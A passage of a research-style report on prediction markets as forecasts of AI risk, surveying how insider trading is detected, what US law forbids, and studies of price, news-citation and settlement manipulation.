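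The ratio can mislead when a market opens at a price close to 0 or 1. A contract on whether Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would appear in the US government's files on Jeffrey Epstein opened at 0.94, rose to 0.996 and settled at 1. Its score was 0.93, although the price had risen by less than 0.06. Nechepurenko therefore accepts a score only if the opening price was between 0.10 and 0.90, the total movement was at least 0.05, and the score stays about the same when the assumed time of the news changes.

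Even a sound score shows only that the price moved early. A contract on whether the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak would appear in the same files scored 0.57, the same as the Bezos market. Nechepurenko found that one wallet accounted for 92.6 per cent of the early "yes" volume. Its owner had traded in more than 5,100 markets since 2022, and so looked more like a professional than an insider with one piece of secret information. The price later halved and recovered, but by then the news was out and traders were apparently arguing about whether a photograph counted as part of the files. Nechepurenko concluded that the score alone was not evidence of informed trading.

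In a first test, the score failed to distinguish 725 markets about politics, regulation and companies from 683 comparison markets, mostly on sports and other subjects where leaks seemed less likely. The comparison markets had positive scores more often. Nechepurenko blames the test's assumption that news broke 24 hours before a market settled. Political news often breaks days earlier, so the period counted as "before the news" included trading after the news was out.

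Most of the documented insider cases involved contracts with a deadline, such as whether the United States would strike Iran by 28 February. The price of such a contract should fall as time passes without the event, so the score can be negative even when traders behave sensibly and nobody leaks anything. Suppose a strike has a 0.50 chance of happening within 30 days and is equally likely on each day. If nothing has happened after 20 days, the chance for the last ten is (0.50/3)/(1 − 2 × 0.50/3), or 0.25. If the strike then happens on day 21, the score is (0.25 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or −0.5.

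A later paper, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026), tries to subtract this expected fall. Its baseline leaves out the division by the chance that nothing has happened yet, so it would put the price in this example at 0.17, which is too low. This error can make a market with no leak appear to have one.

Of 12,708 Polymarket markets in categories where insiders seemed likely, only 88 could be scored, and only 12 of those scores survived small changes in the assumed time of the event. The researcher had also assembled 32 markets from eight publicly reported insider episodes. Only one of these, on the approval of a Bitcoin fund, received a score. It was 0.012, close to no leak, and was not one of the 12 that survived. Fourteen of the 32 could not be scored because their wording was too vague to give the event a definite time. For instance, "custody" could begin with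 a president's capture or with his arrival in the United States. These results show only that this method can seldom detect leaks, not that leaks are rare.

Each approach has its own blind spots:

| Method | An insider it would miss | An innocent trader or market it could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Skill test used by Gomez-Cram and colleagues | A soldier who bets on one raid | A bettor who reads injury news faster than others |
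| Their one-event rule | An employee who uses an old account | A newcomer who bets once on an election and wins |
| Mitts and Ofir's screen | Anyone who stakes less than $500 | A regular who bets heavily just before events and is often right |
| Anti-Corruption Data Collective's Orca profile | An employee who buys a likely outcome at 80 cents | A lucky buyer of longshots |
| Nechepurenko's score | Anyone who bets on a vaguely worded contract | A market that moved on rumour or good analysis |

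All of these methods also work in hindsight, because they require knowing how the market settled, or at least when the event became public. An official has to decide how to interpret a price before either is known. Bartlett and O'Hara describe a signal that an exchange could watch for while a market is open. In contracts about one person or company priced between 30 and 70 cents, a run of trades on the same side predicted losses for market makers, the traders who continuously offer to buy and sell. The direction of those trades also predicted the outcome. But Bartlett and O'Hara count careful private research as informed trading too, so the signal would not show whether anyone had leaked information.

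### The case for letting insiders trade

Hanson has long defended insider trading, arguing that it makes prices accurate sooner. Macey and Enriques (2026) give a legal version of the argument in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. Stock markets direct capital to companies and hold people's retirement savings, and insider trading can damage both functions. A prediction market, by contrast, mainly produces a price, which better-informed traders usually improve. A general ban on trading with non-public information would exclude many of the traders who make that price useful.

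The argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because companies disclose little about their unreleased systems and a regulator may have no better source. But Macey and Enriques would use existing law against traders who break a confidence, while leaving lawfully informed traders alone. They would also keep exchanges from listing contracts that give people very strong incentives to disclose confidential information. That rule might exclude many contracts on an AI company's internal test results. It might also exclude contracts on events that a trader can bring about, which raise the separate problem of outcome manipulation.

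It is also unclear how much sooner insider trading makes the price accurate. An insider makes money by buying while the price is still wrong, so they have a reason to trade quietly. Seventy-one minutes before the news from Iran, anyone relying on the market would have thought a strike unlikely.

Before the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, one new account traded about $34,000, mainly on whether he would be out of office by the end of the month, and made $409,882. On those figures it paid about eight cents for each contract that later paid a dollar, so the price still implied a low chance of an operation that had been in planning for weeks. Several large orders around midnight on the day of the raid preceded a sharp rise in the price. An official watching the market through the night might have had a few hours' warning, but one who checked a day or two earlier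 would have had almost none.

### Do insiders drive other traders away?

Standard theory predicts that market makers will charge everyone more to trade, and eventually leave, because they lose money whenever they trade with someone who knows more, such as a trader with leaked information. The price would then reflect fewer people's knowledge, or the market would close.

Bartlett and O'Hara found that this has not happened on Kalshi. In contracts about one person or company, market makers won 63.4 per cent of the time, gaining 16.34 cents per contract when they won and losing 23.13 cents when they lost. On average they made about 1.9 cents per contract, more than twice what they made on contracts about broad quantities. The profit came from optimistic buyers of "yes" contracts, who overpaid at every price level and whose losses more than covered what the market makers lost to informed traders.

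That depends on optimists continuing to trade. A contract on the Super Bowl attracts plenty of them, but a contract on whether an AI company will report a serious incident may attract hardly anyone except people with a reason to know. A sponsor could keep such a market open with the automated market maker described earlier, which is always available to trade and whose losses are capped. The sponsor would in effect be paying insiders for information that they might have no right to sell.

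When a market has no sponsor, other traders pay for the leaked information. Mitts and Ofir describe the $143 million as a transfer from ordinary participants to people with access to secrets. These losses are a reason to protect bettors, but they don't make the price less accurate. For someone who only reads the price, the losses matter if they eventually drive away the people who keep the market going.

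### Secrets that everyone can read

A public price also reveals information to people who shouldn't have it. A foreign government can watch a contract on an American raid as easily as an American voter can, and on Polymarket it can also track individual wallets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that other users can follow suspected insiders and copy their bets in real time, while an official investigation takes months. The group concludes that only banning the most vulnerable types of market will solve the problem.

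The damage to an AI company would depend on the secret. A leaked release date makes the launch less of a surprise. Attackers who see the price rise on a contract about a security breach could learn that the company has a weakness it has not yet repaired.

Copying also makes it harder to tell where a forecast came from. Someone who copies an insider's bet has looked only at public records and may have broken no rule, yet the bet still rests on the leak. If a hundred people copy one employee, a regulator could mistake that employee's leaked information for the independent judgment of a hundred traders.

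### Selling a warning instead of reporting it

Suppose an employee has seen test results that imply a 0.80 chance of a serious incident at her company. In the market described earlier, she could expect to gain $19.27 by raising the price from 0.50 to 0.80. The regulator would see the new price but not learn which test had failed or what to do about it. She could instead report the results to the regulator, which could then order the company to fix the fault.

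The bet can also delay the report. She does better by keeping quiet until she has finished buying, because the price would rise once the warning became public. In a market with thousands of times as much money, she would gain a lot by waiting.

If the company punishes staff who raise concerns, however, an anonymous bet may be the only warning that gets out, and a vague warning is better than none. But this supports protecting people who report problems more than it supports paying them to trade. The kind of authorised access Abaluck proposes would also give regulators the test results without anyone having to break a confidence.

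### What US law forbids

Knowing more than other traders is not an offence under US law. Under securities law, which covers shares and bonds, liability for insider trading depends on breaching a duty of trust, for instance by using an employer's confidential information for private gain. But Mitts and Ofir explain that most contracts on political or economic events probably do not count as securities, so oversight falls mostly to the CFTC rather than the Securities and Exchange Commission.

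The CFTC's main tool is Rule 180.1, an anti-fraud rule modelled on the securities rule. It allows people to trade on information they obtained lawfully, as long as they deceive nobody. In February 2026 the agency confirmed in an advisory that it could apply the rule to prediction markets, but it had not yet done so in a contested case. Fraud charges under other federal law were also harder to bring, because the stolen information must have commercial value to its owner, and a military plan may have none to the government.

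Prosecutors soon tested these limits. On 23 April 2026 the Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant who had helped plan and carry out the capture of Maduro. Macey and Enriques call it the first American criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. Prosecutors allege that he used classified information to place 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January and made about $409,881. The account that paid about eight cents a contract made a profit within a dollar or so of that amount, but Nechepurenko cautions that no published record confirms the account was his. The CFTC brought its own action against him, and in May it and the same federal prosecutors filed parallel cases against the Google engineer.

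Both cases involve people who allegedly betrayed an employer's confidence, and an AI company employee who bet on secret test results would be in a similar position. Others who profit from a leak are harder to hold liable. For example, the fraternity members who heard about Bezos's plans may have owed him no duty. The main proposal in Congress that Mitts and Ofir discuss would stop elected federal officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on non-public information, but not OpenAI's employees. The final rule that the CFTC approved in December 2026 deals with contracts on listed activities such as war and terrorism, which would not ordinarily include an AI company's product launches or internal decisions.

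Enforcement also varies by exchange. The CFTC supervises Kalshi, which, as Bartlett and O'Hara note, has penalised at least two traders for using non-public information. One was a candidate who bet on his own election, and the other worked in the media and traded on unreleased material. Polymarket has hosted most of the documented suspicious trading. When Mitts and Ofir wrote in early 2026, its legal status was unsettled and it was planning a regulated US exchange, so an insider had good reason to prefer the less regulated version. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, investigators who trace money from a Polymarket wallet often reach a company that pools the funds of thousands of customers, and they need a subpoena to learn whose money it was.

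Even knowing the trader's name would not prove an offence. Macey and Enriques stress that trading data can reveal an advantage but cannot show that the trader obtained or used it in breach of a duty. An investigator needs evidence of the breach from outside the market, such as a message, a record of who opened a file, or a colleague willing to testify. By the time such evidence turns up, the contract has usually settled and anyone who relied on its price has already acted.

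## Can money push a price away from the truth?

Leaked information usually moves a price towards the truth. Price manipulation, which is trading to move the price for some purpose other than profit on the contract itself, may move it away from the truth. For example, a competitor with no information might bid up a contract to make a rival AI company look dangerous. Economists disagree about how long the effects of manipulation last, and Hanson has argued that the threat of manipulation makes prices more accurate.

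### The argument that manipulation defeats itself

In the market described earlier, a trader who raised the price from 0.50 to 0.80 when the true chance was 0.50 could expect to lose $22.31. Anyone who knows the true chance can then push the price back to 0.50 and expect to gain exactly that amount. A manipulator is in effect paying other people to correct her, and the more she spends, the more they can gain by finding out the true chance.

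Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, turned this into a formal model, adapted from one that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model, one trader knows what the contract is worth and others trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of their orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the contract's value given that total. The informed trader hides among the others, so she can trade more when there is more uninformed trading. Her expected profit is

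½ × σᵥ × σᵤ,

where σᵥ is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the contract's value given public information, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. If these are 20 cents and 100 contracts, she expects to make $10. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders raise the second figure to 300 contracts, she expects to make $30. An analyst whose research would cost $20 now has a reason to do it.

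Hanson and Oprea's manipulator has a target price, and her loss grows with the square of the gap between that target and the actual price. The other traders are unsure what her target is. If they know she tends to want a high price, they allow for it, so her average target has no effect. The unpredictable part of her trading works like the extra uninformed orders in the example. More uncertainty about her target raises the reward for being informed, which can make prices more accurate on average.

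In Kyle's basic model, a single informed trader's orders remove half of the variance in the contract's value, however much uninformed trading there is, so a manipulator makes the price more accurate only if she prompts someone to do more research. The argument also requires traders with enough money to trade against her. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), which gave an early version of the argument, assumed that traders care only about expected profit, but real traders run out of money or lose their nerve. The traders opposing her must also be watching the market, and they must suspect that a manipulator might be there, because otherwise they will mistake her orders for informed ones.

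Hanson explained the argument less formally in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, after a critic warned that coal and oil companies would willingly lose money to distort a market on climate change. He agreed that a manipulator's purchase raises the price, but his claim was about the average over everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know. That average matters to someone deciding whether to set up a market, but it doesn't protect an official reading one price on one day from whatever a manipulator has just done to it.

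A reader of the post asked how an insider with secret information could ever move the price from 65 to 64 per cent if traders neutralise a manipulator who tries to lift it to 66. If the price never responded to manipulators, it would never respond to insiders either, because the market maker cannot tell their orders apart.

### Racetracks and laboratories

In the first field test, held at the races, Camerer (1998), *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, bet $500 or $1,000 on a horse, cancelled the bet before the race, and compared the horse with another at similar odds. The bets visibly shifted the odds and drew in a little extra money, but their net effect was close to zero. In a working paper with the same title, Camerer (1996) had concluded that bettors read no information into the bets. The published version suggested that some bettors did read information into them and others did not,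 and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. This is less reassuring, because the two groups might not balance in another market.

It is also unusually hard to mislead other bettors at a racetrack. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) point out in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that a winning bettor earns less when more people back the same horse, so anyone with a real tip should wait until the last moment. A large early bet is therefore poor evidence that somebody knows something. In a prediction market, the price is fixed at the time of the trade, so an insider doesn't have this reason to wait.

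Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in laboratory markets in 2006, in an experiment described in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011). An asset would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they could work out the answer. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push the price up. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

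A further experiment, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added observers who could watch the trading but not take part, and who had to guess the asset's value. The manipulators earned more when more observers guessed the value they were promoting. They tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

In both experiments the manipulators paid for their own trading losses. Several of them also shared a goal, so each had a reason to let the others bear the losses. Deck and colleagues ran an experiment without either restraint. Eight traders each received a signal about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each signal had a two-thirds chance of being right. In 16 of 20 rounds they faced a single manipulator who knew the true value and held a third of the money in the market. Her pay depended on how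 much money outside forecasters put on the wrong answer, and not on her trading results.

Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the price that all eight signals together would justify, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. The justified price ranged from 1.5 to 98.5, while the actual average stayed between 46 and 72. It was enough for the manipulators to make prices uninformative, and they did not need to make them point the wrong way. Inexperienced forecasters still followed the price. The outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative, which is some help to an observer who can see them.

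Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so one unusual group of eight traders could account for much of the difference. They deliberately favoured the manipulator. Their traders also couldn't buy better information, and nobody new could join, which ruled out the response that Hanson and Oprea rely on. Some real markets rule it out too, because outsiders can't research an AI company's secret test results however much money is on offer. A company that knows those results and wants to keep regulators from guessing them is in much the same position as the manipulator in this experiment.

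### Attacks on election markets

Rhode and Strumpf collected cases from real elections. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A 13-point fall the month before had taken about 45 minutes to reverse.

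The October trader would have lost more than a tenth of the stake by buying back immediately. But the attack received wide press coverage for about $20,000, when a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost $200,000. If the trader wanted publicity, it did not matter that the price recovered before most people read about the attack.

Election betting was once a much bigger business. In 1916 New Yorkers bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and newspapers accused them of rigging the odds. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 accusations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing between 1880 and 1944. Around the times when Democrats allegedly tried to manipulate presidential odds, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points over two days and then fell back sharply. When they included state and city races,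 the price was still above its earlier range after five days. But these are only accusations, and nobody knows what the odds would have been without the suspicious bets.

During the 2000 US presidential contest, one researcher tested whether his bets could move prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. He made 11 planned trades, worth $3,116 or about 2 per cent of all trading, and used a digit of the Dow Jones share index to choose which candidate to back. On average, half the effect on the price had gone within two hours and all of it within twelve.

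The exceptions came when he bought two of the exchange's contracts at once, one on who would win the popular vote and one on the candidates' shares of it. The effect then lasted about a day. Someone with real inside news would probably buy both, so other traders had more reason to take the move seriously. A manipulator who trades the way an insider would may therefore do better than one who spends more.

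### Random bets in 817 markets

Eleven trades in one election could not show much about other questions. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a far larger experiment on Manifold, a platform where users create their own markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 yes/no markets on subjects including elections, wars, sport and the speed of AI development. They randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by five percentage points, lowered by five or left alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

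The markets whose prices Rasooly and Rozzi had raised began about ten points above those whose prices they had lowered. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so other traders had undone less than half of the effect of bets that contained no information. They had not originally planned the 60-day check, and its estimate is rough, but the 95 per cent range of about 3 to 8 points still excludes zero.

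Their explanation is that traders learn from the price. Suppose a trader first believes that an event has probability π and then sees a price p. Her new belief is

λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far she trusts the price. If she starts at 0.50, sees 0.55 and has a λ of 0.4, she moves to 0.52. The random bet has partly persuaded her, and she will no longer bet the price all the way back. If every trader had a λ of 1, nobody would push it back at all. The learning that lets real information spread through a market also preserves the effect of a meaningless trade.

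Limited money and a dislike of risk can also keep traders from fully correcting a price. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated 11 traders who had both constraints and ignored the price when forming their beliefs. Their bets reversed only about 40 per cent of a five-point shock. Prices recovered further in simulated markets with more traders, or with traders who agreed more closely beforehand.

The real markets differed in much the same way, as these results after one week show:

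| Feature of the market | Share of the shock reversed with it | Share reversed without it | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| High trading volume in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| High total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Many comments from users | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Many traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |

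Metaculus gave traders an estimate to compare with the price, so they had less need to learn from the price. Recent trading seems to protect a market better than a large volume built up over months, perhaps because it means people are still watching. Most of these differences are statistically weak on their own. Rasooly and Rozzi also did not assign the features at random, so busy markets may have recovered faster for some other reason. But some effect of the shocks was still detectable even in the busiest groups they examined.

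The size of the moves can explain why these results differ from the quick recoveries in Iowa and on TradeSports. Traders can see that something is wrong when a president's chances fall from 54 to 10 per cent on an afternoon without news, but a rise from 40 to 45 per cent could easily reflect another trader's good research. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very large moves may fade because nobody believes them. They also think their figures understate the danger, because they made only one bet in each market and a determined manipulator could make several.

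### Does real money make a difference?

Manifold's main currency, mana, was a kind of play money. Users could buy 100 mana for a dollar and donate winnings to charity at the same rate, but could not turn mana back into dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 mana to move by five points, so each of their shocks cost at most $2, and nobody could earn much by correcting one.

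Manifold's users did care about money. When the company announced it would cut mana's charitable value to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in a week. The prices were also good forecasts in general. Events priced near 40 per cent happened about 40 per cent of the time, so it is harder to dismiss the experiment as a test of careless traders. A platform's prices can therefore be accurate on average while a particular price is still open to manipulation.

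In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in these markets with shocks of four points, at an average cost of $15.72. In a plan registered beforehand, they calculated that 110 markets would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect. The gap between the prices they had raised and those they had lowered began at eight points and narrowed, but remained on each of the six days for which they had complete data. Manifold then closed the Sweepcash markets.

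Prices in the Sweepcash markets appeared to recover faster than in the main experiment, but those markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, traders reversed 43 per cent of the shock in Sweepcash and 51 per cent in mana. With so few markets, the difference means little, but there is no sign that using cash alone protects a price.

These stakes were still tiny compared with those on Polymarket. Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a shock of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to reverse and would look more like an informed trade. Tetlock found another reason not to rely on money alone when he compared frequently traded contracts on financial and sporting events with less liquid ones. Prices in the liquid contracts were no better calibrated, and they were worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

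When a sponsor adds liquidity to a market, it takes more money to push the price away from the truth and more money to push it back. The reward for correcting the price grows in the same proportion. More liquidity therefore helps if informed traders have enough money to make the correction, and it may do harm if only the manipulator has that much.

### One trader with a large share of the money

Older exchanges capped investments, which limited how much anyone could distort a price. The cap was $500 on the Iowa markets and a few thousand dollars per market on PredictIt, another US exchange. Kalshi, a newer exchange, announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. That autumn a French bettor staked about $45 million on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win the presidential election, and the price rose. Trump won, so the bettor may have been well informed rather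 than trying to manipulate the price.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with one or more "whales", traders with biased beliefs and far more money than anyone else. The whales moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of all the money multiplied by the size of their error. This fits the formula Wolfers and Zitzewitz derived, in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. By that formula, a trader who holds a fifth of the money and is 30 points too optimistic raises the price by six points if everyone else believes the true probability.

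The distortion faded as other traders learned, but it lasted longer when they followed the price or were slow to change their minds. In each round of the simulation, a trader combined her previous belief with a new signal about public opinion. At the simulation's average weight of 0.3 on the previous belief, two rounds remove about nine tenths of an error, compared with 22 rounds at a weight of 0.9.

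The result comes from a simulation, so it depends on how Smart and colleagues programmed the traders. The most generous assumption is that every trader receives new, roughly accurate evidence in every round. Opinion polls give election traders something close to that. Traders betting on whether AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years have no equivalent, so a distorted belief could last much longer.

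Smart and colleagues suggest limiting trade sizes or total budgets where exchanges can enforce this. A limit would restrain a wealthy manipulator who used a single account, but it would equally restrain an informed trader who wanted to correct the price.

### What it costs to get a number into the news

A manipulator needs to distort a price only briefly if journalists quote it while it is wrong. Polymarket now supplies data to the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, and rival exchanges have deals with CNN, CNBC and Fox. An article stays online after the price recovers, and few newspapers would correct it because the odds had changed.

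Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, measured how often such moves reach the news. They collected 6,990 articles from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned prediction markets, and traced 918 quoted odds to specific contracts. In 173.7 million trades, they found 44,976 "dislocations", which are price moves of at least five points during a burst of unusually heavy trading on one side.

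In the three days after a price dislocation, journalists cited the market about 33 per cent more often than usual. The trading may not have caused the extra coverage, since a candidate's bad debate could both move the price and prompt the articles. The size of the price move mattered much less to coverage than how prominent the market already was.

Ibrahim and Zaki then divided the amount of trading that accompanied a five-point move by the chance that journalists would cite the market within a week. If $50,000 of trading accompanied a move and the chance of a citation was one in 15, the result would be $750,000. The actual figure was about $0.7 million to $1 million for both obscure and famous markets, because obscure markets were cheaper to move but journalists cited them less often.

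The figure measures money that changed hands, which is not the same as the cost of getting news coverage, because a manipulator receives contracts in return and some of them may pay out. A manipulator who also tipped off a reporter might need far less. The $20,000 attack of 2004 was much cheaper, but it is a single case that people remember because the press covered it. A company with a lot to gain or lose from the market price could afford even $1 million. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) similarly noted that moving a small election market costs little compared with the budget of a national campaign.

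Markets that are obscure and cheap to manipulate are the most worrying for a regulator. Manipulators have little reason to target them while hardly anyone quotes their prices. If an agency announced that it would consult a little-traded contract on AI safety, manipulators would have a reason to target it, and they would need only enough money to move the price.

### Which questions are hard to manipulate?

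Together, the experiments suggest that a price is hardest to distort when many people trade the contract every day and can check it against an independent estimate. It also helps if the question settles soon, because people who correct an error are then paid quickly. A contract on next month's inflation rate has all of these advantages, but typical questions about AI risk have few of them.

Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would not settle by the end of 2025, remarking that very long-dated ones may be relatively easy to manipulate. They also excluded markets with fewer than ten traders. A contract on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2036 would have been excluded for its settlement date, and it might well have too few traders as well. Specialists also disagree widely about such risks, and in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations disagreement made prices easier to shift. Their average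 results therefore probably understate how vulnerable this kind of market is to manipulation.

Low probabilities make manipulation harder to correct. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 3 per cent and the market maker described earlier is quoting 0.03, with b = 100. A manipulator can raise the price to 0.08 for $5.29. To push it back, an informed trader must spend $98.08 on "no" contracts, for an expected profit of $2.19. If the contract settles in ten years, that is a return of about 2 per cent over the decade. The five-point rise is also small enough for other traders to believe, even though it more than doubles the stated risk.

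A sponsor could supply some of the missing protection by paying interest on open positions, as in Maresca's simulation, which would make it more worthwhile for traders to correct forecasts about the distant future. A sponsor could also publish an outside estimate next to the price, provided the people who make it do not look at the market first. Abaluck's AI evaluators would not meet that condition, because he wants them to consider public market prices, so a manipulated price could raise their forecasts too.

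## Can forecasters change the outcome they are paid to predict?

Forecasters can win a bet by changing the event or the measurement that settles the contract, which is called outcome manipulation. For example, an employee who has bet against a product launch could delay it, or persuade whoever settles the contract that the launch did not count. Other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, because the price is wrong, but they cannot do this when a trader makes her own forecast come true. A published forecast can also change an event without further action by the forecaster, because people react to what they read.

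### Betting on your own work

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, whose actions together determine the outcome. For example, suppose each leads a team whose work is needed for a software release, and a contract pays $1 if both teams deliver on time, 50 cents if only one does and nothing if neither does. Alice trades first, Bob may or may not trade after her, and then each decides whether to deliver on time.

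The market maker described earlier has b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50. Alice buys until the price reaches 0.80, after which she earns more by delivering on time, whatever Bob does. Bob can earn about $22.31 either by delivering too and buying until the price is almost 1, or by delaying his half of the release and pushing the price back to 0.50. At any price above 0.80 he would earn more by delaying, so Alice stops at 0.80. If Bob delivers and buys, she makes $47.00 and together they make about $69.31, the most the sponsor can lose.

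Bob has not used his knowledge of the project, and Alice's price reveals very little of hers. If she had guessed differently about Bob, she would have pushed the price down to 0.20, and both would have delivered late. In either case the final price is almost exactly right, so anyone checking the market's record afterwards would count it as an excellent forecast. A good track record is the usual evidence that a market deserves trust, but it cannot rule out outcome manipulation.

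The result changes if Bob will probably stay out of the market and do his job. Alice then has to estimate what he will do, and her price reveals what she knows. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, gives two examples for the logarithmic rule. The price becomes informative only if Bob is more than 83 per cent likely to stay out in one example, and more than 96 per cent likely in the other. Even then, Alice may deliver late because she has bet that she will.

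The model leaves out the salary and reputation that an employee would risk. The temptation is also weaker when hundreds of people each have a small effect on the outcome. But at an AI company, a few people can decide many of the events that interest regulators. A single reviewer may be able to delay a release by asking for another week of testing. The staff who run a benchmark choose which version of the AI model to test and when to publish the score. A handful of managers and lawyers may decide whether to disclose an incident.

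Delay is the easiest of these to arrange, since an engineer can hold up finished work but cannot instantly complete unfinished work. It is also hard to detect, because a colleague with an honest safety concern would ask for extra time too. Bets that a model will be released by a certain date are more dangerous, because an employee who stands to win money if it comes out by 30 June has a reason to overlook a fault found on 28 June.

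Abaluck suggests that companies give employees money to trade on internal markets. This could therefore backfire, because it would bring more of the people who decide outcomes into the market. A company could bar them from trading contracts on their own work, but it would then lose some of the best information, since, as Chakraborty and Das observe, a trader's advantage sometimes comes from the power to affect the outcome.

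### Paying forecasters not to do harm

A sponsor could instead change how it pays. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied payment rules under which no forecaster gains by making things worse for the sponsor.

One such rule uses a bonus. Suppose a company pays each forecaster $100, minus $100 times the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a model launches on time and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who forecasts 0.10 earns $19 if the launch is on time and $99 if it isn't, so she would earn $80 more by sabotaging it. If the company also pays every forecaster a $100 bonus when the launch is on time, she earns $119 for an on-time launch and still $99 for a late one. The bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so she still maximises her expected reward by forecasting honestly.

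These bonuses are expensive. With 500 forecasters, the company would owe $50,000. Shi and colleagues proved that every rule that never rewards harm has this problem. In the worst case, the ratio of its cost to that of an ordinary rule grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

For safety incidents, such a bonus could also do harm, because a company that paid its staff whenever a year passed without a reported incident would be rewarding them for not reporting incidents.

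### Moving the number that settles the bet

Changing a measurement can be cheaper than changing the event it measures. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested whether holders of this contract were trading Bitcoin just before the period ended to push its price past the starting level.

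After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds of each period relative to the rest of the period. The increase was nearly four times as large when traders still gave the two sides roughly even chances, which is when a small push to the price matters most. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas trades based on real news should have had a more lasting effect.

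Such a push need not cost much. In periods with unusually strong late buying, net purchases in the last ten seconds came to about $1.7 million. The buyers keep the Bitcoin, so if they overpaid by 0.03 per cent, they would lose about $510 before fees. In a typical period of this kind, the suspected manipulators together held roughly 8,800 "up" contracts, each worth $1 if the push succeeded.

Dai and colleagues classed a period as manipulated if its late trading was among the most lopsided 10 per cent. When the market had given one side at least a 90 per cent chance, the other side won 34 per cent of the time after lopsided late trading in its favour, compared with 1 per cent in other periods. Manipulation may not explain all of this difference, because real news can also cause a burst of trading and change the winner.

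They then identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over roughly two months. Each had traded in at least five of those periods and made at least $2,000 in them. As a group, the wallets roughly broke even the rest of the time. This fits manipulation, but choosing wallets by their winnings also picks up lucky traders.

Better evidence comes from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket began to settle the contract on the average price over a minute instead of a single reading. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement figure only a sixth as much. The extra late trading in evenly balanced periods disappeared, although traders with real news would have had no reason to stop. Pushes against a heavy favourite were followed by an upset 2.5 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent just before the change.

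Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts had shown much weaker signs of manipulation even before the change. Late trading rose by about 7 per cent, and the price did not move back afterwards. A longer contract gives the price more time to move away from its starting level, so a final push decides the outcome less often.

### Leaderboards and incident reports

A contract on which company's model tops a public leaderboard on 30 June has the same weakness as the original Bitcoin contract. If two models are a point apart, one company could enter a specially tuned version on 29 June and withdraw it in July. Settling the contract on the average ranking over several months, or on a randomly chosen date, would make this harder. Dai and colleagues also suggest limiting how many contracts one person can hold.

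The finding about longer contracts may not carry over to AI. Bitcoin's price depends on trades by a great many other people, which tend to outweigh a manipulator's trades over time. An AI company's staff control its releases and disclosures, so a year-long contract gives them more time than a five-minute one to arrange the result they want.

Adding more sources also helps less when the sources depend on one another. The Bitcoin contract settled on a figure that combined prices from many exchanges. Pushing the price on Binance still worked, because traders who exploit price differences keep prices on the exchanges close together. Similarly, consulting five databases of AI incidents would offer little protection if all five copied their entries from one company's report.

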